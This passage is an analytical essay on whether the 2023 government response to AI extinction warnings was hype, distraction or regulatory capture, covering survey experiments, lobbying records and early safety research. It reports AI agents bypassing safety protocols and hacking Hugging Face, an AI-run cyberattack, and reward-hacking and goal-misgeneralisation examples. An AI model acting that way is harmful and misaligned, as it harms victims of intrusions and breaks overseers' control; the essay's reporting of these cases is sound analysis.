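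Michelle Donelan had defended the summit's narrow agenda by arguing that no other international forum had worked in depth on frontier models alone. Kayser-Bril's colleague Oliver Marsh answered in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that plenty of well-funded organisations already did so, and that a government should use its influence to help people who had less. He mentioned workers in Kenya who had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT. He also compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent in a year on lobbying the European Union with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main philanthropic funds spent on civil society work on AI. The lobbying figure presumably covered much besides AI, and while the comparison shows that companies had far more money to make themselves heard, it doesn't show that talk of extinction made the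 imbalance worse.

Marsh wanted to keep the new safety institutes but have their staff also examine labour conditions, data collection and environmental effects, and help check whether high-risk systems met the standards in the EU's planned AI law. If he is right, Britain gave a useful institution too narrow a remit. That would be a flaw in the 2023 turn, though a smaller one than the word "hype" suggests.

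### The distraction argument in premises

Everyone in this dispute agrees that AI was already harming people in 2023. The critics also need to show that talk of extinction took attention away from those people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the steps this would require. On their reconstruction, the argument begins by attributing four effects to discussion of extinction:

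- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing that they should regulate themselves;
- companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders aim legislation at future AI.

The argument's next premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is hardly neutral, but readers can check its reasoning.

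Swoboda and colleagues mostly examine whether talk of extinction caused the four effects. Executives in tobacco and energy dominated policy debates without doomsday scenarios, so power and money seem enough to explain why AI executives do. Against the claim about legislation, they point out that Biden's order also covered present harms. They also cite Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Newsom is a poor example, since a veto in September 2024 is weak evidence about what ministers neglected the previous autumn.

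The conditional premise is weaker still. Even if all four effects are real, distraction follows only if attention, money and political effort are fixed, and over several years they are not. A government can hire more people, and voters who start to worry about one danger from AI may become readier to hear about others. Swoboda and colleagues cite search trends and the continued funding of AI ethics organisations as signs that interest in present harms held steady or grew. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) found in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the two camps support many of the same policies and both stress the need to assess AI's possible harms.

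In the short run, however, attention can be in fixed supply. The Bletchley summit lasted two days and had just over a hundred participants, so a place that went to a company executive could not go to a union official. The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about public debate but much stronger as a claim about the summit's guest list. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, but defend the summit's focus by saying that international meetings naturally choose global problems, as climate summits put warming ahead of local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but the signatories of the October letter also objected to being excluded from the summit.

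Price replied to Nature's editors that people should care about both kinds of risk. He accepted that limited time and money force choices, and he thought people would choose better if they considered the short and long term together. Like Sunak, he thought a grave enough danger deserves attention even when it is unlikely. The critics could accept that and still ask why ministers had invited so few of the people AI was already affecting.

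### What the experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited people through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a prediction to fit the results.

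One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants in the first experiment rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. Those in the second experiment rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The third experiment used all three measures.

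The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12 increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

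In the second experiment, though, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05 for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 instead, too small to distinguish from zero. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, a fair conclusion, though more cautious than their title.

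Some people who worry about extinction drew a broader conclusion. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said the experiments showed that the distraction claim "simply is not true". They showed only that a few headlines did not reliably make members of the public less worried about bias or lost jobs. Gilardi was more measured, saying in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

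The critics were mostly complaining about governments, and a survey of the public cannot settle that complaint. A minister may still worry about biased software but spend her limited time on rogue AI. To test the claim about officials, researchers would have to compare what governments did before and after the spring of 2023, using records such as committee hours, staff posts, research budgets and the cases regulators pursued. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happened to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

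The evidence about officials is thin. Kayser-Bril observes that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI, whereas von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech. That is decent evidence that extinction risk was added to the agenda, but it does not show that other risks were dropped. He adds that she praised the companies' voluntary commitments in the same speech and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI law. The sequence is suggestive, but companies also lobbied for lighter rules in ways unrelated to extinction.

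In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that stories about AI narrow the choices officials consider. They base this on an analysis of manifesto-style texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Marc Andreessen and DAIR, which show what campaigners want but very little about how ministries spend their time.

At least some legislators agreed with the warning about distraction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it named were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, but did not include biased loan decisions or underpaid data workers. Officials who stop thinking about extinction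 may turn to other security threats, so the critics cannot assume that the freed attention would go to the people they have in mind.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings about extinction are a poor way to distract the public from present harms, though they may still have distracted ministers.

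### Whether the warnings backfired

In 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered a third version of the complaint, that the warnings did damage because governments believed them, even if nobody was being cynical. Marcus has long argued that people overrate large language models, but he also thinks society should work much harder on AI safety. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he criticizes campaigners who said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, was only a few years away. He thinks they sped up the technology they wanted to slow down.

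Marcus argues that these campaigners' warnings worked as free publicity for the companies because the campaigners seemed independent of them. The companies grew rich on a promise they had not kept, and the White House came to regard language models as essential to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the government use his company's models for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, rejected those limits and signed a contract with OpenAI that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable software in war, and that nobody will listen when real AGI approaches.

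He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the campaigners imagined that officials would respond sensibly to a careful argument. They spent years describing uncontrollable machines and, in Mock's view, did not consider what the people running the American government would do after hearing that AI was "the hinge of history". A chemist who publicly warns that a new compound would make a terrible weapon faces the same problem, because generals may hear the warning and want the weapon.

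The mechanism is plausible. Nature's editors raised a similar worry in 2023, when they wrote that doomsday stories encourage nations to race. But Marcus says only that hype "perhaps in part" explains Hegseth's aggression. Officials had other reasons to want AI, since they could try the products themselves and companies were eager to sell to them. To show that the warnings influenced these officials, Marcus would need evidence about how they formed their views, but he offers only the order of events.

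Marcus's argument also depends on his belief that the campaigners were wrong about the technology. If language models are as powerful as the campaigners claimed, governments that want them have not fallen for hype, although the warnings may still have sped up the race. Even if Marcus is right on every point, the fault lies with the warnings for raising officials' ambitions, since the measures of 2023 did not themselves push anyone to race.

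### The same claims in autumn 2026

Sceptics had restated their case before the latest alarm began. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) accused believers in extinction risk of misdirecting public money, helping dominant firms escape privacy and competition law, and persuading people to accept present harms to avoid a future apocalypse. He quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who said companies were openly concentrating power while conversation drifted to "science-fiction scenarios". Bender joked in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

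In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. The British magazine Prospect objected that interviewers had accepted such claims because the people making them built the technology. Bender complained in the magazine that reporters either ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe of University College London warned that if governments build rules around a fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies".

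Prospect is right that knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on how societies respond to one, and a figure like Hubinger's has all the problems that Narayanan and Kapoor identified. But the magazine also says that technology leaders now seem to believe their own myth, which concedes that the warnings are not merely a sales technique.

The news site Truthout gave a more financial account, arguing that the companies must keep investors convinced that AGI is imminent because they have borrowed or committed enormous sums, $665 billion in OpenAI's case. It also complained that the panic had led to little legislation, because lawmakers feared losing a race with China. This complaint is closer to Marcus's account than to that of critics in 2023, who worried that officials would write laws for the wrong dangers.

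Truthout argued that the real threat came from systems it called non-autonomous. But it also reported that models from several developers had bypassed safety protocols and entered networks without authorisation, and that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The distraction argument needs a clear line between present harms and imagined ones. El Louadi drew one in November 2025, when he listed misaligned superintelligence as a speculative risk with no observed effects. The Hugging Face attack does not refute him, since it did not require superintelligence. But it was a present harm with an identifiable victim, and also a small case of the loss of control that critics in 2023 had asked governments to stop talking about.

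## The case that it served the leading AI companies

Some critics call the alarm hype that sold products and drew attention away from other issues. Others say that the leading AI companies welcomed talk of catastrophe because it would bring regulation that they could afford and their rivals could not. Venture capitalists, AI researchers and smaller companies have all made this second accusation, and by 2026 senior officials in the Trump administration had too. It is easier to check than the charge of hype, because companies leave records when they hire lobbyists, write to governors and donate to campaigns.

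### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because a licence that newcomers struggle to obtain protects the firms that already hold one. Most people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have this in mind. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition, under which a policy is captured if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Companies can therefore also capture policy by lobbying for weak rules or none, but a good law that a company lobbied for is not capture.

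The economist Bruce Yandle described how regulatory capture can happen without a conspiracy. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops had to close, and they did not need to meet with the Baptists.

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's idea to AI. The Baptists were people who sincerely believed in AI doom, and the bootleggers were executives who, in Fortune's paraphrase (2023), exaggerated the danger to get regulation that "cements their market position and hobbles the competition". Fortune's writer thought the analogy was worth considering, but accused Andreessen of attacking straw men and being too relaxed about the harm AI could do.

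The bootleggers-and-Baptists pattern would explain how independent scientists and the heads of AI companies came to sign the same sentence about extinction in May 2023. But showing that the scientists were sincere would not reveal the companies' motives, and showing that a company acted out of self-interest would not prove that AI is harmless.

### How a rule can favour the firms it binds

If a licence to build advanced AI cost every company $10 million a year in lawyers, security staff and safety tests, a firm with $10 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* made this point in July 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all calling for regulation. Those companies already had the staff and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups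 and open-source developers did not.

Approval delays also favor established companies, which can keep selling their approved models while officials test the next one, whereas a newcomer earns nothing until its first model is approved.

A licence could also make developers responsible for preventing misuse, which open-source developers may be unable to do however much they spend. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but once a developer has published a model, anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot withdraw it.

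A compute threshold seems to remove the first two problems, since it applies only to companies that can afford enormous training runs. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and so help start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. This is true when the rule takes effect, but it may not stay true. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $12.5 million in six years, and a threshold that officials never update will start to catch smaller firms. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that critics it spoke to during the Bletchley summit saw the 10^26 figure in President Biden's order as an arbitrary limit on a general-purpose technology. Its writer illustrated their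 objection with an analogy, admittedly "too glib", of requiring a licence to buy a hammer when the government could simply punish assault.

However, the order asked companies above the threshold only for reports and did not require them to get permission. A company does not need a large legal department to report that it has trained a model, so the order protected the leading firms from competition much less than a licence requirement would have. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that even strict rules would matter much, saying that regulatory barriers to entry were beside the point "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That is persuasive for companies that want to build the largest models from scratch, but less so for those that adapt open models someone else has trained, because a rule that discouraged developers from publishing such models would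 hurt them too.

### The accusations, from 2023 to 2026

At the end of May 2023, Lazar and colleagues wrote that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". That October, just before the Bletchley summit, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, told an interviewer that the fear of extinction was overblown and that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023).

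Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture AI regulation. He said that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He later repeated the charge against Anthropic, after the company reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher rules in response. LeCun said Anthropic was using questionable research to frighten politicians into shutting out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

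David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, brought the accusation into government. In May 2025 he conceded on his podcast that mass unemployment and loss of control were legitimate worries, but said that Anthropic sensationalised them and that people should ask why. That October he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for a body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state vehicle offices known for long queues, and predicted that slow approvals would let China win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks and is clearly sympathetic to Sacks.

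Amodei published an essay in September 2026 asking the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks told them to go ahead, arguing that their two companies were the frontier and could slow it without anyone's permission. He said that if they insisted on a regulator first, he would treat the proposal as "just another bid for regulatory capture". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that days later Sacks suggested somebody had orchestrated the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warnings had set off the new alarm.

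It is fair for Sacks to challenge a company that calls its own product dangerous, but his challenge overlooks the reason for wanting an agreement. If only one of the companies slows down, its customers can move to the other, and the danger stays about the same. Competition law makes an agreement difficult because rivals who jointly restrict output are acting like a cartel, whatever their reasons.

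Amodei therefore asked the government for a waiver. This alarmed Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. On 15 September he said that companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption from competition law were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he also warned that the request could look like "moat digging".

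It is unclear how much the companies asked for. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a broad exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that rivals could already discuss safety without a waiver, and several competition lawyers agreed. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, called the plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules. If Lehane and the lawyers are right, a narrow waiver would be harmless but mostly unnecessary, and a broad one would deserve Ferguson's suspicion.

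Sacks and Ferguson also disagreed about the market. Sacks called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, while Ferguson had said in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious" and that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that Ferguson was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. If Sacks is right, the two companies came to dominate without any licence to protect them, but if Ferguson is right, their lead is fragile and they have a stronger motive to ask for protection.

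Most of the accusers also have something to gain. Meta published its models while LeCun worked there, Andreessen and Sacks come from venture capital, and Gomez sells a competing product. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, and cite Andreessen and LeCun among their examples. These interests do not make the accusers wrong, just as Altman's and Amodei's interests do not make their warnings of catastrophe wrong.

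### Funded fellows and friendly advisers

The most detailed evidence of influence from 2023 concerns philanthropists, and companies appear in it mainly through their links to those philanthropists. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation, Bordelon (2023) found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

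Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of the companies that licences would affect. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. One of its senior staff, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Its funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also gave the think tank RAND more than $15 million in spring 2023. In April 2023, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a licensing proposal to several policy groups, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

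Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that licensing would entrench existing monopolies because only a few companies could cope with it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or choose their offices. RAND said that donors did not influence its recommendations, and that Alstott had wanted the proposal kept private because it was unfinished. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into his philanthropy.

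The investigation shows that people who feared catastrophe had unusual access to the senators writing AI bills, and that many of them shared a funder. It does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic directed them. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". If the network was working for Anthropic, it was promoting a policy that one of the company's founders had rejected. Congress did not adopt licensing.

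British officials changed their approach much faster. In March 2023 the government's policy paper on AI mentioned existential risk only briefly, calling it high impact but low probability. By September Rishi Sunak was planning a summit on frontier AI. The investor Ian Hogarth, who had warned in the Financial Times of a race to "God-like AI", chaired the new taskforce. He had earlier invested in Anthropic and in Conjecture, an AI safety company. The taskforce announced four partner organisations that summer, and three of them had funding from donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good and gives AI risk a high priority. In July several think tanks with links to the movement published a paper with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on regulating frontier models, which discussed licensing. One of the think tanks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience,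 presented it at Downing Street to the prime minister's advisers on AI.

Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). The government denied that effective altruism was driving its policy and said it had consulted widely. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies with the movement, pointed out that its think tanks had petitioned ministers for years without much success. He doubted that they had become any better at it and thought the world had changed instead.

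Some of those who feared AI most were uneasy too. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture said that close ties had made part of the movement subservient to the AI companies, which he called the real story of capture. Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thought that people with deep connections to the companies could not regulate them fairly. Unlike Ng, they feared that officials who relied on these advisers would be too gentle with the companies.

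### What the companies lobbied for

The critics' best evidence is Altman's testimony in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. OpenAI would have been among the first companies to hold such a licence.

In Europe, where a binding law was close, OpenAI had instead sought lighter rules. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models should not in themselves count as high-risk under the EU's AI law, a label that brings strict duties. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had also tried to weaken the law by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced. A firm using thresholds to hold back smaller rivals would normally want them low.

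California provided a clearer test, because its legislature passed bills aimed at the largest developers. SB 1047, in 2024, would have made them write safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive talent out of the state. Anthropic first asked for amendments to soften it. After legislators adopted many of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he said he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have come under the bill, supported it, while Andreessen's firm campaigned against it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

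The milder SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted federal or European oversight.

By then Altman had reversed himself on licences. In May 2025 he told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. By the middle of 2026 he was asking for regulation again.

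The companies also paid for election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Andreessen's firm said in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. In August 2025 it joined Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and other donors in setting up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) with more than $100 million in commitments. Meta created its own committees. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026, super PACs with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump were attacking people who worked on AI safety as "doomers". Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, was paying creators to make videos about AI safety, and its application form mentioned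 a budget of $100,000 a month.

Whether this record supports the charge depends on the company. Meta has mostly opposed binding rules on frontier models, so it cannot have been using them to shut out rivals. OpenAI called for licensing when nobody was about to impose it, then resisted the bills that legislators were considering. Anthropic is the hardest company to defend against the charge, because it has supported binding rules and its lobbying and campaign donations fit its critics' description. But it opposed licensing in 2023, and SB 53, which it supported, does not require anyone to get permission to build a model, so neither position matches Stigler's classic form of capture.

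### How influence works in practice

Some of the most useful evidence about the companies' influence comes from outsiders who watch the lobbying. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with AI policy experts, including a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank employees. They contacted no one who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each expert saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

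The most common answer, in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or influencing the questions officials ask before they start writing rules. Experts said companies set the agenda for later regulation by publishing their own safety policies and signing the White House's voluntary commitments. Companies also told policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to beat China. Experts mentioned ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and funding for academic research in ten. In nine, they described companies withholding information or choosing what to share, including OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

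Some of the companies' methods are subtle. A former congressional staffer said that they preferred to argue about technical details, which they knew far better than anyone in government, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. By one count the study cites, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them.

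Most interviewees feared that the result would be weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought this was not yet a goal because AI developers had not managed to make money from their products. That reason no longer holds. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a column hostile to Anthropic, put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion after its stock-market listing, so it now has a large market position to protect.

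Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. The researchers chose a small group, partly by referral, so the answers cannot represent the whole field, and the American government had few binding AI rules to capture. Even so, the answers are a problem for both Sacks and the companies, because people who watched lobbying closely saw plenty of it and thought that most of it pushed towards less regulation.

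### What the replies leave standing

Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten argued in 2026 that every version of the claim that AI extinction fears are a corporate plot is "clearly false". His first reason is that people with nothing to gain from AI companies are just as worried as those who run them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Yoshua Bengio never depended on a major AI company, and surveys of academic researchers find similar concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

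This is a strong reply to anyone who says that companies invented the fear. It is a weaker reply to Yandle's version of the charge, in which most believers are sincere. Hinton could be honest and an incumbent could still have helped draft a particular clause. Sacks has tried to extend the accusation to the believers, claiming that Open Philanthropy paid for a global publicity campaign. According to Fortune (2025), he cited polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is poor evidence of what one charity's grants achieved.

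Alexander's second reason is that the executives voiced their fears before they founded their AI companies. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman wrote about the threat to humanity in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Alexander says Musk had no business interests in AI at the time, but Musk had already invested in DeepMind. The dates still make it very unlikely that the executives made up their fears to protect their companies.

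But Altman's 2015 post also unintentionally supports the other side. He wanted regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and by the end of that year he was running a laboratory that saw itself as one of the good guys. Someone who sincerely believes that his own company is the safest will also believe that rules favouring it are in the public interest. Officials need to check whether that is true, even when the person telling them is sincere.

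Another reply is that companies lobbied against binding bills. Levine told Politico that many organisations funded by Open Philanthropy were supporting strong regulation over companies' objections. If the leading firms had wanted rules to keep out competitors, Google and OpenAI ought to have welcomed SB 1047, but they opposed it. This counters the claim that incumbents as a group engineered the rules, but not the claim of capture in the wider sense that Wei and colleagues use. Companies that praise regulation in public and resist it in private may end up with voluntary commitments that officials describe as oversight. Fladgate reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, which it could do because the arrangement was voluntary. Critics who thought governments had been too gentle could point to that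 refusal.

A different problem is that people who had worked on AI policy in government later took jobs with an AI company. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. Sunak became an adviser to the company in October 2025, while still a member of Parliament, and said he would give his pay to charity. The committee that reviews former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the British government for Anthropic until two years after he left office. According to Fortune (2026), many people had expected him to take a senior post in Silicon Valley after his defeat in 2024, and few believed his denials.

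None of this is evidence that the hope of a job influenced what he did in 2023. His advisory post began two years after Bletchley, and a prime minister who wanted such a post would hardly have needed to host a summit about losing control of machines. His job does affect how much weight his present opinions carry. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sunak backed him and said that voluntary testing, right for 2023, was no longer enough. "When the labs themselves are asking for speed limits, governments should listen," he added. NDTV reported the remarks and noted his role at Anthropic. As prime minister he had used the developers' warnings as a reason to act, judging them as an outsider. He now advises one of those developers, so his agreement is not independent confirmation that Amodei is right. British ministers who deal with Anthropic also know that one of their predecessors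 went to work for it.

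## The case that governments were late, not rash

People who call the 2023 response late admit that governments acted in a hurry, but blame their earlier inaction. Researchers had written about losing control of AI for decades before ChatGPT, yet when ministers took an interest, only the companies were testing advanced models. They also argue that most of what governments did in 2023 was cheap.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

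In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person would design still cleverer machines, so people would never need to invent anything else. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he added the condition that people could keep the machine sufficiently under control. Much of later AI safety research has been about whether they could.

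By the late 2010s researchers could demonstrate, on a small scale, the difficulty of getting a program to pursue the goal its programmers intended. In a 2017 study, a simple program earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. That reward only roughly matched what the programmers wanted. In a 2022 study, a program was correctly rewarded for opening chests with keys, but during training it also picked up the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes both studies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, although he doubts that such failures would grow into a catastrophe.

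In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts, who put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three, though "bad" covers much less than extinction. In another 2016 survey, people who had published at a leading AI conference gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. Of these respondents, 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks, and 12 per cent wanted less. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites those figures and adds that AI could conceivably cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence.

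Some people in the industry were already thinking about government involvement. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, said in 2017 that he hoped to get rival laboratories to cooperate on safety. OpenAI's policy adviser, Page Hedley, suggested to executives that a coalition of laboratories might eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to a New Yorker account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Hedley recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they would raise money and win.

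Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for AI, meaning no event after which everybody knows that everybody else thinks it is time to act. If he was right, a government that waits for an obvious signal will act too late. He was partly wrong, since ChatGPT did persuade politicians that they could discuss the subject without looking foolish.

These warnings are old enough that officials had time to think about them, though their age doesn't make them true. Governments could have hired a few specialists in 2017, when it would have cost little and few people were frightened.

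### What AI researchers said when asked

A warning deserves more weight if people who do not campaign about it share the concern. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run four relevant surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to about 20,000 people who had published the previous year at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 per cent.

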